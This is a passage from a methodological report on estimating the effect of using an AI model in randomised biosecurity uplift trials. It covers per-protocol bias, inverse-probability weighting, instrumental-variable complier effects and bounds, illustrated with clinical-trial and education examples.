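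| Restrict a model to vetted users | Access and control arms, with the control arm free to use the other AI tools it normally would | The effect of access for people who have alternatives |
| Add a safeguard | One arm with the safeguard, one without it, and a control arm | The effect of the safeguard, including people's attempts to get round it |
| Release a model's weights | Trained participants with a version that doesn't refuse, compared with equally trained participants using existing open models | The effect of access among people who know how to use AI |
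| Rule out large uplift for a determined attacker | Control, access, and access with coaching, with bonuses, no refusals and participants whose background resembles the attacker's | The effect of coached access and, if coaching works only by increasing use, the effect among people it induced to use the model |
| Prepare for more skilled users | Training for everyone before randomisation, separate results by AI skill, and a test of the model alone | The effect of access among people with more skill than most have today |
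| Find out which tasks a model helps with | Random assignment of short tasks within each person | The effect of access on each kind of task |

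## Comparing participants who used the model with those who did not

Even with coaching, bonuses and an easy login, some people in the access arm will barely use the model. Researchers who want to know the effect of use may set these people aside and look only at how the others did. There are three common ways of doing this.

If a trial asks the access arm to use the model, a per-protocol analysis drops the people in that arm who didn't use it and the people in the control arm who used AI, then compares the rest. An as-treated analysis keeps everyone but groups them by whether they used AI, so a control participant who used a chatbot at home counts as a user and an access participant who never logged in counts as a non-user. A dose-response analysis looks only at the access arm and tests whether people who used the model more, measured in messages, tokens or hours, succeeded more often. Hong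 and colleagues report per-protocol results and results by token use for the 2025 laboratory trial.

Murray and colleagues also count "modified intention-to-treat" analyses, which leave out anyone who never took a first dose, as a kind of per-protocol analysis. An uplift trial does the same thing if it drops everyone who never sent the model a message.

All of these analyses lose the protection of randomisation, because the participants chose how much to use the model. *Interval-cohort designs and bias in the estimation of per-protocol effects* describes per-protocol analyses as observational analyses of data from a randomised trial.

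### A model that does nothing

Suppose a model has no effect on anyone. Each arm has 100 people. Half of them are able and succeed 40% of the time, and the other half struggle and succeed 10% of the time. Each arm therefore has 25 successes, and the effect of access is zero.

If half of the access arm use the model heavily and nobody in the control arm uses AI, the results depend on which participants are in that half.

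| Comparison | Only the able use it heavily | Only the strugglers use it heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Access arm and control arm, as assigned | 25% − 25% = 0 | 25% − 25% = 0 |
| Per-protocol: heavy users and the control arm | 40% − 25% = +15 points | 10% − 25% = −15 points |
| As-treated: heavy users and everyone else in the trial | 40% − 20% = +20 points | 10% − 30% = −20 points |
| Dose-response: heavy users and the rest of the access arm | 40% − 10% = +30 points | 10% − 40% = −30 points |

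The per-protocol error is the smallest of the three because the control arm still contains both people who would use the model if offered it and people who would not. The dose-response comparison compares these two groups directly. It can also look the most convincing, because if abler people use the model more, success will rise steadily with the number of tokens, which looks like cause and effect.

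Recruiting more people doesn't remove the bias. With 1,000 people per arm, the 95% interval for the 15-point difference would run from about 10 to 20 points, which excludes the true effect.

The same bias can hide a real effect. If the strugglers are the heavy users and the model adds 15 percentage points to their chance of success, they succeed 25% of the time, as often as the control arm. A developer could then report that even heavy users showed no uplift, although the model had more than doubled their success rate. Comparing the arms as assigned would show a gain of 7.5 percentage points.

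The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied which Microsoft engineers took up GitHub Copilot CLI, an AI agent run from the command line. Engineers who had been submitting at least two code changes a week had 34% higher odds of trying it than engineers who had submitted none, and the busiest engineers were also more likely to keep using it. A simple comparison of users' and non-users' output would therefore have favoured the tool even if the tool had no effect.

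Engineers who had used an older version of Copilot almost every working day had 83% higher odds of trying the new tool than those who had never used the older version, but lower odds of staying with it. So the definitions "any use" and "sustained use" can include different people, and switching between them may change the size or even the direction of the bias.

### The placebo that seemed to save lives

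The classic warning about such comparisons comes from the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of several drugs, including clofibrate, in men who had survived a heart attack. After five years, 20.0% of the men assigned clofibrate had died, against 20.9% of those assigned a placebo. But about a third of the men in each arm had taken less than 80% of their pills, so the drug may have worked for those who took it.

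In 1980 the investigators compared death rates by how faithfully the men had taken their pills. James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* gives the five-year figures:

| Arm | Died, among men who took at least 80% of their pills | Died, among men who took fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% |

Men who took their pills regularly were less likely to die than those who did not, whether the pills contained clofibrate or a placebo. The gap was even larger in the placebo row, although the placebo could not have kept anyone alive. Someone who saw only the clofibrate row might have credited the drug with preventing about four deaths in ten.

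The investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics measured at the start, but the gap in the placebo arm shrank only from 13.1 points to 9.4. The trial had also used a two-month run-in period and admitted only men who took at least 80% of their placebo pills during it, but those who later stopped still differed greatly from those who carried on.

A trial of aspirin after heart attacks found the same pattern. In its placebo arm, 5.1% of the men and women who took their pills faithfully died, compared with 22.0% of those who did not. According to the James Lind Library, nobody has established why. People who take their pills faithfully may look after themselves better in other ways, or people may stop taking their pills because they are getting sicker.

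Similar explanations could apply to an uplift trial. A conscientious volunteer may consult the model every day, but she may also read the instructions twice and keep careful notes. Another volunteer may stop using the model because he is already failing and has lost hope.

Researchers have no placebo chatbot to reveal such differences, but they could approximate one by giving both arms the same interface and switching off the AI for the control arm. If the control participants who use the notebook and search tools most also succeed most, diligence probably explains at least some of the heavy users' success in the access arm.

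### The per-protocol effect is not the per-protocol analysis

A per-protocol analysis may fail to estimate the per-protocol effect. Cole, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Bias in Estimates of Per Protocol Treatment Effects*, note that the usual approach of excluding people who broke the protocol is valid only if people break it completely at random within each arm. This condition isn't met if participants who are bored, busy or confused are more likely to stop using the model.

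The effect of using the model is still worth estimating despite the flaws of this analysis, because it may be what a regulator needs to know. Murray and colleagues say that estimating it requires a clear protocol, data on the factors that influence both adherence and the outcome, and a suitable adjustment for those factors.

The protocol has to specify when a participant may stop. Murray and colleagues give the example of CHARM, a trial of the heart drug candesartan. Its protocol required patients to stop taking the drug if they developed kidney problems or low blood pressure. A patient who stopped for either reason had followed the protocol, so they still count as adherent for the rest of the trial.

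An uplift trial could similarly ask participants to consult the model at every step unless it has refused to help with that step twice. Someone who switches to a video after two refusals has followed this protocol, unlike someone who switches out of boredom. Requiring participants to keep asking however often the model refused would be a clearer rule, but the trial would then estimate the effect of behaviour that few real attackers would copy. If a protocol is ambiguous, Murray and colleagues allow researchers to specify more than one version of it in advance.

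### Weighting the users

Once the protocol is clear, researchers can try to correct for the fact that some kinds of people are more likely to follow it. This is simplest when the task is short and people decide at the start whether to use the model. Only differences that already existed can have influenced that decision, so researchers need to adjust only for those.

Inverse-probability weighting is one way to compare participants who used the model with those who did not. It weights each user by one divided by the probability that a person like her would use the model. If one in five people like her used it, she counts as five people.

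Suppose again that the model does nothing, but now 40 of the 50 able people in the access arm and 10 of the 50 strugglers use it.

| Users in the access arm | People | Successes | Probability of use | Weight | Weighted people | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 40 | 16 | 80% | 1.25 | 50 | 20 |
| Struggling | 10 | 1 | 20% | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 17 | | | 100 | 25 |

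Without weights, the users' success rate is 34%, 9 points higher than the control arm's. Weighting restores the original mix of able and struggling people and lowers the users' success rate to 25%, the same as the control arm's, which removes the false effect.

Weighting works in this example because ability is the only thing that affects both use and success, and the researchers measured it. In a real trial, they would need to measure at least participants' laboratory experience, skill with AI, motivation and free time. If motivated people both use the model more and practise more, and nobody measured motivation, the weighted estimate will still be too high.

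The method also needs enough users of every kind. If only 2 of the 50 strugglers used the model, each would have a weight of 25, and one lucky success would raise the estimated success rate by 25 points. If no strugglers used it, their probability of use would be zero and no weight could be calculated. Any method of adjustment would then have to assume how strugglers would have done with the model.

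### When failure leads to use and use prevents failure

A trial that lasts for weeks is harder to analyse because participants keep deciding whether to use the model. Someone who gets stuck in the first week may use the model more in the second, or may stop using it. Being stuck also makes participants less likely to finish, so researchers have to adjust for it. Otherwise, heavy users may look worse only because more of them were stuck.

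But whether she gets stuck also depends on how she used the model earlier. Its advice in the first week might have prevented the problem or caused it. Murray and colleagues call this treatment-confounder feedback. They give the example of a drug for anaemia in patients with kidney failure. Doctors use a patient's haemoglobin level to choose the next dose, but the level itself depends on earlier doses.

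Suppose a two-week trial has 100 people per arm. Everyone in the access arm uses the model in the first week, which leaves 40 of them stuck at the end of that week instead of 60. People who are stuck go on to succeed 10% of the time, and those on track succeed 50% of the time. Using the model in the second week doesn't change anyone's chance of success.

| Group | Stuck after week 1 | On track after week 1 | Total successes |
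|---|---|---|---|
| Control arm | 60 people, 6 successes | 40 people, 20 successes | 26 of 100 |
| Access arm | 40 people, 4 successes | 60 people, 30 successes | 34 of 100 |
| Access arm, people who also used the model in week 2 | 30 people, 3 successes | 12 people, 6 successes | 9 of 42 |

Using the model in both weeks raises the success rate from 26% to 34%, an effect of 8 points. But an analyst who looks only at the people who used it in both weeks finds a success rate of 21%, about 5 points below the control arm. The model appears to do harm because most of the people who kept using it were stuck.

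Comparing stuck people only with stuck people, and people on track only with people on track, removes the bias but also removes the model's benefit. The model helped only by keeping people from getting stuck, so the success rates are the same in both arms, 10% for stuck people and 50% for people on track, and the model appears to do nothing. In practice the comparison could be even more misleading, because people who get stuck despite the model's help may be weaker than those who get stuck without it.

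Weighting avoids both errors. Of the 40 stuck people in the access arm, 30 kept using the model, so each of those 30 counts for 40/30. Of the 60 people on track, 12 kept using it, so each of those 12 counts for 5. The weighted successes are 4 among the stuck and 30 among those on track, or 34 in 100, which gives the correct estimated effect of 8 points. Unlike the direct comparison, the weights correct for who kept using the model in the second week without removing the model's effect in the first.

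Weighting is one of the g-methods, a family of techniques that James Robins and collaborators have developed for this problem since 1986. Another is the g-formula, which predicts the outcome at each stage and adds up the results. Among people who kept using the model, 10% of those who were stuck and 50% of those on track succeeded. Applying these rates to the 40 stuck people and the 60 on track again gives 34 successes. Murray and colleagues recommend g-methods whenever there is this kind of feedback, and prefer these two because they give absolute success rates.

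The adjustment usually makes an estimate less precise. In a trial of Mediterranean diets that Murray and colleagues describe, the intention-to-treat analysis found 12.9 fewer heart problems and deaths per 1,000 people after three years, with a 95% interval from 5.4 to 21.1. The weighted estimate of the per-protocol effect was 21.3 fewer, with a wider interval from 3.8 to 44.8.

### Trying again with the placebo arm

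The Coronary Drug Project allows a rare test of these methods, because taking placebo pills should have no effect on the risk of death. In *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, Murray and Hernán (2016) used a copy of the data that the trial's statistician had kept after the official tapes became unreadable.

The 1980 team had assumed that a man who missed a visit had taken no pills. But men who missed a visit were more likely to die soon afterwards, so this assumption put many dying men in the low-adherence group. Murray and Hernán's first change was to carry forward each man's last known level of adherence, and to stop following him in the analysis if he missed more than three visits in a row.

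With that change, the gap in five-year deaths was 11.0 points. Adjusting for differences at the start of the trial reduced it to 7.0. Weighting for events during the trial, such as new heart symptoms or changes in medication, reduced it to 2.5, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 7.0.

*Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) repeated the analysis with methods that accounted for when each man died. Its main estimate was almost exactly zero, and its other estimates ranged from −0.7 to 4.5 points.

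These results undermine the old lesson that nobody can adjust for adherence, but they are weaker evidence that an adjusted estimate from an uplift trial would be right. The interval around the main 2018 estimate runs from about −12 to 13 points, so the data are also compatible with a large remaining bias. The researchers had 39 measurements from the start of the trial and repeated most of them every four months for five years. They could also compare their answer with the correct one, which they knew, whereas nobody knows the true effect of use in an uplift trial.

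### Records that make adjustment possible

Researchers have to plan for adjustment before the trial starts, because chat logs alone don't show why people used the model. Murray and colleagues advise collecting regular data on adherence and on anything that predicts both adherence and the outcome. In an uplift trial, a two-minute survey at the end of each session could ask how far the participant had got, whether she was stuck, how confident she felt and how many hours she had worked. Each survey needs a date so that researchers can use a report that she was stuck on Tuesday to help explain her use of the model on Wednesday.

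Monthly surveys would miss most of this. Murray and colleagues cite simulations in which the bias in the per-protocol estimate grew with the time between visits. The intention-to-treat estimate doesn't have this problem, because it needs no information about what happened between assignment and outcome.

Researchers should not automatically count a missing record as non-use. People who give up may stop answering surveys and coming to the laboratory. Coding them as non-users would make the remaining users look more successful, as the 1980 coding did for participants who took their pills regularly.

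To detect a failed adjustment, Murray and colleagues recommend a negative control, such as an outcome the treatment could not have affected. An uplift trial could use a practice task that everyone completed before getting access, as long as the adjustment doesn't include its score. If the weighted users still did better on it than the control arm, the weights haven't made the groups comparable. Passing this check is reassuring but proves little, since the groups might differ in ways the practice task doesn't capture. A sensitivity analysis can then show how strong an unmeasured difference would have to be to explain the whole result.

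In a trial with 50 to 100 people per arm, an adjusted per-protocol estimate works best as a secondary result. An analysis based on random assignment does not require measuring every reason participants used the model, although it relies on other assumptions.

### Sorting students by how they used AI

Education researchers have begun to group students by how they use AI, not just by whether they have it. This is worth studying, since asking a chatbot for a hint is very different from asking it for the answer. But it brings back the problem of comparing people who chose to behave differently.

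Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (*Beyond Access*, 2026) ran a four-week summer course in probability and statistics at the University of Tehran. After the first week, they divided 50 students into three groups by hand, balancing them on early test scores. During practice, one group had no AI, another could use a chatbot freely, and a third had the same chatbot plus training and weekly reminders to ask for reasoning and hints instead of answers. Everyone took the quizzes and the final exam without AI.

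Three raters read the chats and scored them against six rules for good use. Based on these scores, the researchers moved two students from the unrestricted group to the guided group and two the other way. They did this before looking at the outcome statistics, so they could not have chosen which students to move based on their marks. They also excluded students who had missed two or more topics, which left 37 in the sample.

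In the regrouped data, guided students scored 70.4 out of 100 on the final exam, compared with 56.2 for unrestricted students and 56.0 for students without AI. The 95% interval for the 14-point gap between guided and unrestricted students ran from −1 to 29. The gap on the last quiz was about 16 points, with an interval from just below zero to 33.

The study can show that students who received guidance used the chatbot differently. In the groups as originally assigned, guided students followed an average of 3.2 of the six rules, compared with 2.4 for unrestricted students. Even this comparison is not randomised, because the researchers assigned students to the groups by hand.

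This comparison can't show that better use caused better exam results. An unrestricted student who asks for hints without any training may well be unusually good, and moving her into the guided group raises that group's average whether or not hints help. With 12 students in each group, if the guided group exchanged two students who score 50 for two from the other group who score 80, the gap would widen by 10 points. Also reporting the scores by original group would show readers how much the four moves mattered. Amanlou and colleagues call their findings associational.

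In *Characterizing Students’ LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning*, Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati studied 68 students in two offerings of a university course on reading and criticising research papers. Students could use AI for their homework if they reported how, and 23 used it at least once. The students took three midterm exams without AI. On the first, those who had used AI averaged 71.2% and the others 79.6%. By the third, the gap had shrunk to less than 2 points.

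Among the users, the 16 who relied on AI less scored 7 to 8 points higher on average than the 7 who used it for at least half of their homework. Students who mostly brought their own ideas or drafts to the AI scored about 10 points higher on the first midterm than those who mostly asked it to produce ideas, summaries or answers, but that difference disappeared later.

The study usefully shows what students do when they are free to choose whether to use AI, including how their use changes during a term. But nobody assigned them to use AI or to avoid it, and there was no exam before the homework began. Weaker students may have turned to AI because they found the course difficult. The shrinking gap also doesn't show that students learned to use AI well, because the group of users changed between exams and the exams may have differed.

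One student's record shows how hard it is to tell cause from effect. The student used no AI before the first midterm and scored 65%, well below the average for non-users. The student then began using AI to summarise papers for every assignment, and scored 48% and then 38% on the next two midterms. Park and colleagues suggest that relying on summaries may have weakened the student's ability to work through new material. They may be right, but the student was already doing poorly before using AI, and the scores might have fallen without it.

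## Estimating the effect of use from random assignment

Researchers can estimate the effect of use without comparing users with non-users. They compare the two arms as assigned, then divide by how much more the access arm used a model:

complier effect = effect of access ÷ difference in use

In the trial with 100 people per arm, the estimate is (22% − 10%) ÷ (60% − 0%), or 20 percentage points. This calculation reverses the dilution rule, so the researchers don't need to know why 40 people didn't use the model.

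Economists call random assignment an instrument, meaning something that affects the outcome only by changing whether people get a treatment. Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects*, trace the calculation to a method for fitting straight lines that Abraham Wald published in 1940. Economists who used it commonly assumed that a treatment has the same effect on everyone, which is a poor assumption for a chatbot. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993; journal version 1996), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, showed what the ratio means when effects differ between people. It is the average effect among compliers, provided that researchers assigned people at random, nobody's result depends on another person's assignment, the arms differ in use, there are no defiers, and the exclusion restriction holds.

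If nobody in the control arm can use a model, every user in the access arm is a complier. The ratio is then also the average effect on the people who used the model, as the textbook chapter *Framework for Instrumental Variables* shows.

### Dropouts, shared advice and defiers

Dropouts can make randomly assigned arms no longer comparable. If ten failing control participants leave and researchers exclude them, the control arm has 10 successes among 90 people, or 11.1%, and the estimated effect of use falls from 20 points to about 18. When the outcome is finishing a task, researchers can avoid this by counting everyone who drops out as a failure, since they haven't finished it.

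Participants who share the model's advice can bias the estimate in either direction. If people in the access arm share tips with friends in the control arm and three more of those friends succeed, the effect of access falls to 9 points and the estimate to 15. If they instead share tips with non-users in the access arm and three more of those non-users succeed, the estimate rises to 25. Keeping the arms in separate rooms, as Hong and colleagues did, helps prevent sharing between arms but not within the access arm.

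The difference in use is the one condition that a trial's own records can confirm.

Defiers, who would use a model only when denied access, can make the effect of access zero even when the model helps everyone who uses it. In an example adapted from Angrist and Imbens, 40 of every 100 people are compliers, whose chance of success rises by 10 percentage points when they use the model, and 20 are defiers, whose chance rises by 20 points. Giving everyone access makes the compliers start using the model, which adds 4 successes on average, and makes the defiers stop, which removes 4.

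If the control arm has no access to AI, there can be no defiers, meaning people who use AI less when offered access. If control participants can use a chatbot, comparing the amount of use in the two arms provides a partial check for defiers. If access never reduces anyone's use, the share of participants who send more than a given number of messages, whether 1 or 500, should be at least as large in the access arm as in the control arm. If a clearly larger share of the control arm sent over 500 messages, access must have reduced somebody's use, perhaps because people with a better model need fewer messages. Passing the check doesn't prove that there are no defiers, because increases in some people's use can offset decreases in others'.

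### When the offer has an effect of its own

The exclusion restriction is the hardest assumption to defend. Random assignment doesn't guarantee it, as the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham stresses in *Canonical Research Designs IV* (2023). For example, researchers have used the Vietnam draft lottery to study how military service affected men's later lives. But a man with an unlucky number might have stayed at university to avoid the draft, and the extra education could have changed his earnings even though he never served. Jones argues in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models* that in some common settings the assumption is likely to fail among people like him, whose treatment the instrument doesn't change.

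Participants in an uplift trial know which arm they are in, and Kelly and colleagues warn that having AI may increase people's motivation and engagement. In the table, 60% of the access arm use the model, its true effect on them is 20 points, and each side effect changes the success rate of one whole arm by 3 points.

| What else assignment does | Access arm | Control arm | Effect of access | Estimated effect of use |
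|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 10% | 12 points | 20 points |
| People with access try harder | 25% | 10% | 15 points | 25 points |
| People with access work less, counting on the model to rescue them | 19% | 10% | 9 points | 15 points |
| People without access lose heart | 22% | 7% | 15 points | 25 points |
| People without access work harder to make up for it | 22% | 13% | 9 points | 15 points |
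| Only the access arm gets a course that teaches laboratory skills | 25% | 10% | 15 points | 25 points |

Dividing by the share of the access arm who use the model magnifies each error. A 3-point side effect of the offer moves the estimate by 5 points when 60% use the model, and by 30 points when 10% do. So when few participants use the model, the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the offer has no side effects, which nobody can verify.

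Some changes in motivation don't break the assumption. If a chatbot's friendly answers keep a participant working when she would otherwise have given up, that is part of the effect of using it. The assumption fails when the offer affects her in a way that doesn't depend on her using the model. Paskov and colleagues leave open whether researchers should treat behaviour driven by expectations as a distortion or as part of realistic AI use. Researchers can reasonably include it in the effect of access, because people outside the trial will also know that they have the model, but they have to exclude it from the effect of use.

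### Checking the exclusion restriction

Murray and colleagues say that no data can verify this condition and that it is less likely to hold in unblinded trials. They ask researchers to justify it and to run tests that could show it is false.

One justification for assuming that assignment has no side effects is that participants don't know what they were assigned to. *A Bayesian Framework for Latent Compliance Modeling in Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) makes this argument for METRICAL, a trial in nursing home residents with moderate to severe dementia, who were unlikely to remain aware of the trial. Staff could still have treated residents differently, so the paper uses a weaker assumption, that side effects may exist for individuals as long as they average out to zero among similar people. Participants in an uplift trial know whether they were offered the model, and there is no particular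 reason to expect the effects of eagerness and complacency to cancel out.

To test whether assignment itself affects participants' work, uplift researchers can tell participants their arm on Monday and switch the model on only on Wednesday. Nobody will have used the model by Tuesday evening, so if the arms already differ in hours worked or steps completed by more than chance would explain, assignment itself had an effect. The test covers only the first two days, and disappointment among participants denied the model may take weeks to build up.

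The non-users' results provide another check. In the example, 4 of the access arm's 40 non-users succeeded, so about 4 of the control arm's 10 successes should come from similar people. If 12 non-users had succeeded, that would be more than the control arm's total, and either chance or a broken assumption would have to explain it. This check catches only large violations, because the offer would have to raise the non-users' success rate from 10% to over 25% before their successes exceeded the control arm's total.

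Researchers can also compare effort between arms. In the 2025 laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found similar self-reported effort and frustration in both arms, which is reassuring, although a questionnaire might not detect a 3-point side effect. Kelly and colleagues suggest reporting results with and without adjustment for time spent. Adjusting for time could remove part of the model's effect, however, because a useful model may keep people working longer.

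None of these checks is conclusive, so researchers can reasonably show how the estimate changes if the assumption is slightly wrong. If the offer alone could have changed the access arm's success rate by anything from −3 to +3 points, they can subtract that amount before dividing and report 15 to 25 points instead of 20. Chance adds uncertainty at both ends of that range.

Unequal training is easier to prevent than unequal motivation, because researchers can train everyone before randomisation, as Hong and colleagues did.

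### The wrong cut-off

Even if the offer has no effect of its own, researchers can break the exclusion restriction by defining use too strictly. In a new hypothetical trial, half of the access arm use the model heavily, 30% use it lightly and 20% never open it, while the control arm has no AI.

| Use when given access | People | Successes with access | Successes without | Gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
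| Heavy | 50 | 15 | 5 | 20 points |
| Light | 30 | 6 | 3 | 10 points |
| None | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 points |
| Everyone | 100 | 23 | 10 | 13 points |

Dividing the 13 points by the 80% who used the model at all gives 16.25 points, the correct average over all users. Dividing by the 50% who used it heavily gives 26 points, although the heavy users gained only 20. This figure is too high because it counts the 3 successes that the light users added as part of the heavy users' gain.

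A stricter definition of use makes the error larger. Kelly and colleagues give the example of requiring use on 80% of tasks. If only 20 people in this trial met that standard, the estimate would be 65 points.

Angrist and Imbens prove that coding a graded treatment as all-or-nothing tends to exaggerate the average effect of each step up in use, but still gets its sign right. The size is also right only when assignment moves people from just below the cut-off to just above it and causes no other changes in use. A regulator who reads that "committed users" gained 26 points can therefore take it as evidence that the model helps on average, but not as a measure of how much it helped those users.

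### What can be learned about heavy users

Any use is the right cut-off for the division, but its answer includes people who typed one question and closed the window. A regulator who is worried about attackers will care more about the 50 heavy users. Random assignment gives only one equation for the two unknown effects:

0.5 × heavy users' effect + 0.3 × light users' effect = 13 points

The answer narrows considerably under the modest extra assumption that light users' average gain was at least zero and no larger than heavy users'. The effect on heavy users must then lie between 16.25 and 26 points, the results of the two divisions. The assumption can fail if light users are the people who got exactly what they needed from their first question.

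Angrist and Imbens call the weighted average effect per step of use, described earlier, the **average causal response**. If no use is scored as 0, light use as 1 and heavy use as 2, access raises use by an average of 1.3 steps. Dividing the 13-point effect of access by 1.3 gives 10 points per step. The calculation needs the earlier assumptions to hold at every level of use, including that access never reduces anyone's use.

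The average of 10 points per step doesn't give the effect of heavy use. Doubling it gives the right answer here only because heavy users happened to gain twice as much as light users. If the light users had gained nothing and the heavy users 26 points, the average would still be 10 points per step. The result also depends on how researchers score use. If heavy users sent ten times as many messages as light users and researchers scored them as 10 instead of 2, the same calculation would give an effect of about 25 points for heavy use.

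In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a more general approach, principal stratification, which compares the arms within principal strata. In this trial, the strata are would-be heavy users, would-be light users and never-users. In the access arm, 30% of heavy users succeed with the model, but researchers don't know the success rate of the would-be heavy users in the control arm.

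The never-users account for about 2 of the control arm's 10 successes, which leaves about 8 for the 80 would-be users. To divide those 8 between heavy and light users, analysts usually assume that the two groups would do equally well without the model once they adjust for measured traits such as laboratory experience. Both groups then have a 10% success rate without the model, and the effect for heavy users is 20 points. But if the heavy users were more able in some unmeasured way and had 7 of the 8 successes, their true gain would be only 16 points. Random assignment does not prevent this error, which is the same kind that biases comparisons of users with non-users.

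**Bounds.** Without that assumption, analysts can still calculate the lowest and highest effects that fit the data. The control arm's would-be heavy users had between 0 and 8 of its successes, a success rate of 0% to 16%. Their gain from access was therefore between 14 and 30 percentage points. This range is valid only if assignment was random, there was no interference between participants, the control arm had no AI, and the offer itself had no effect on non-users.

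In 1997, Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl worked out the tightest such limits on the effect of giving everybody a treatment, using random assignment and the exclusion restriction but no assumption about defiers. The same reasoning gives a much wider range of 5 to 55 points for the effect of making everyone use the model heavily, because the 50 people who didn't use it heavily might all have failed or all have succeeded if they had.

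Murray and colleagues find that bounds are usually too wide to help with decisions, and each limit also has its own confidence interval. The range for the heavy users is more useful because, ignoring sampling error, they gained at least 14 points. A developer that had promised to keep gains below 10 points would therefore have broken its promise, whatever one assumes about the light users.

**Predicting use from earlier traits.** Researchers can also compare groups of people who seemed likely before the trial to use the model heavily or lightly. Suppose half the participants have a lot of experience with AI. With access, 80% of them use the model heavily and 10% lightly, compared with 20% and 50% of the inexperienced half. Access adds 17 points in the first group and 9 in the second. There are now two equations:

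0.8 × heavy + 0.1 × light = 17 points

0.2 × heavy + 0.5 × light = 9 points

Solving the equations gives 20 points for heavy use and 10 for light use. This method is attractive because both 17 and 9 come from randomised comparisons. However, it assumes that heavy use has the same effect in each group, and that light use does too. If experienced heavy users gained 22 points and inexperienced ones 12, heavy users would still gain 20 on average, but the equations would give about 22.5 for heavy use and 6 for light use.

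The method also needs a large trial. With 100 people per arm, the 95% interval for the effect of heavy use would run from about 0 to 40 points. Researchers can still report the 17 points directly as the effect of access among people with AI experience, which requires no assumption about their use. They should choose the traits from a pilot or earlier data, because a rule fitted to this trial's access arm can pick up chance patterns that don't apply to the control arm.

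### Confidence intervals when few people use the model

In the trial with 60% use, dividing the interval for the effect of access by 0.60 gives an interval of about 3 to 37 points for the effect of use. This treats the 60% as exact, although another sample might have had 55 or 65 users. Allowing for that variation hardly changes the interval, because the difference in use between the groups is large compared with its margin of error.

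Chance variation in the number of users matters much more when only 10% of people use the model. A trial with 100 people in the access arm could easily record anywhere from 4 to 16 users. If the effect of access were 2 points, the estimated effect of use would be 50 points with 4 users and 12.5 with 16. The standard formula gives an interval of about −66 to 106 points for the effect of use. A safer method, which Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin published in 1949, tests every possible effect and keeps those that fit the data. It gives an interval of about −86 to 126 points. Both intervals are too wide to be very informative, but the standard one also understates the uncertainty.

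The estimate is least reliable when the control arm uses AI almost as much as the access arm. If the true shares of users are 55% in the access arm and 50% in the control arm, chance can easily make the recorded share higher in the control arm. Dividing a 1-point gain in the outcome by a recorded difference in use of −2 percentage points would put the effect of use at −50 points, making a helpful model look very harmful. When researchers can't distinguish the difference in use from zero, the Anderson–Rubin interval has no limit in at least one direction, which accurately reflects the uncertainty. They should then report the effect of access and say that the trial can't estimate the effect of use.

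A large sample doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Angrist and Imbens illustrate their method with American men born in the 1930s. Those born early in the year started school at an older age, so they could legally leave with less schooling. Men born in the first quarter had 0.15 fewer years of education than those born in the fourth, and earned about 1.3% less per week. Dividing the difference in earnings by the difference in education gives a return of 8.9% for each year of schooling. Even with data on 162,515 men, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 13%, because quarter of birth changed schooling so little.

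Dividing doesn't make an inconclusive trial conclusive either. Murray and colleagues report results for women in the Norwegian screening trial, where the invitation changed the 15-year risk of bowel cancer by −0.19 percentage points (interval −0.49 to 0.11). For women who would attend if invited, the estimate was −0.27 percentage points (interval −0.72 to 0.18). The second estimate is larger, but its interval is wider, and both intervals include zero.

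### Whose effect is it?

Some economists doubt that the complier effect is worth estimating. Angus Deaton argued in 2010 that researchers let the instrument determine whose effect they measure, then present the answer as if it were the one they had wanted. James Heckman has argued that researchers should start from a policy question and model how people choose, since different instruments affect different people's choices. In medicine, Murray and colleagues also note that researchers usually can't identify the compliers in a trial, and that finding the corresponding people outside it is even harder.

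In the schooling example, at most about 2% of the men completed eleventh grade because they were born late in the year. The estimate applies only to those men and a few others like them, and nobody can identify them in the census. It would be a poor guide to the benefits of subsidising university.

Imbens replied that researchers would often prefer the average effect for everyone, but the data may not be enough to estimate it. In a trial with never-users, no one observes how those people do with the treatment. He argued that it is better to report the effect the data support and state separately any assumptions needed to extend it to others. Estimating the effect for everyone means filling in the missing outcomes, usually with a model of behaviour that may be wrong.

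Whether the objection matters depends on the decision. Compulsory schooling laws produced the compliers in the census study, so a minister considering raising the leaving age should be interested in people like them. Similarly, the compliers in an uplift trial are people who use the model because they were given access, and releasing or withholding a model changes what such people can do. These compliers are also easier to identify than Deaton's criticism suggests. When the control arm has no AI, the compliers in the access arm are the participants who used the model, so researchers can describe their skills, read their chats and compare them with the people who ignored it.

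The objection is much stronger when the question is about determined attackers. The complier effect removes the dilution from people who never used the model, but not the dilution from people who used it half-heartedly. Dividing by the difference in use also doesn't correct for the other ways volunteers differ from attackers.

Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured. If the 60 compliers in the original example were 45 beginners who gained 24 points and 15 trained biologists who gained 8, the average of 20 would describe neither group well. Reporting both figures would let readers choose the one closer to the threat they have in mind. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends this kind of separate reporting because the threats differ so much. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment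 to act on what they learn. Insiders can bypass verification and monitoring. States may gain less relative to what they can already do, but a modest improvement in their capabilities could matter more.

Even after an adjustment for expertise, volunteers differ from attackers because they do not want to cause harm and do not work in secret for a year. Paskov and colleagues observe that when researchers rely on stand-ins for attackers, the estimate depends on how well the incentives and the framing of the task reproduce an attacker's behaviour. The volunteers who used the model heavily are probably the closest match, although some will have done so only because they were stuck. The range of 14 to 30 points for heavy users is therefore more relevant to a judgement about attackers than the average of 16.25 points for everyone who opened the model, though it is less precise.

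## The 2025 wet-lab trial analysed by access and by use

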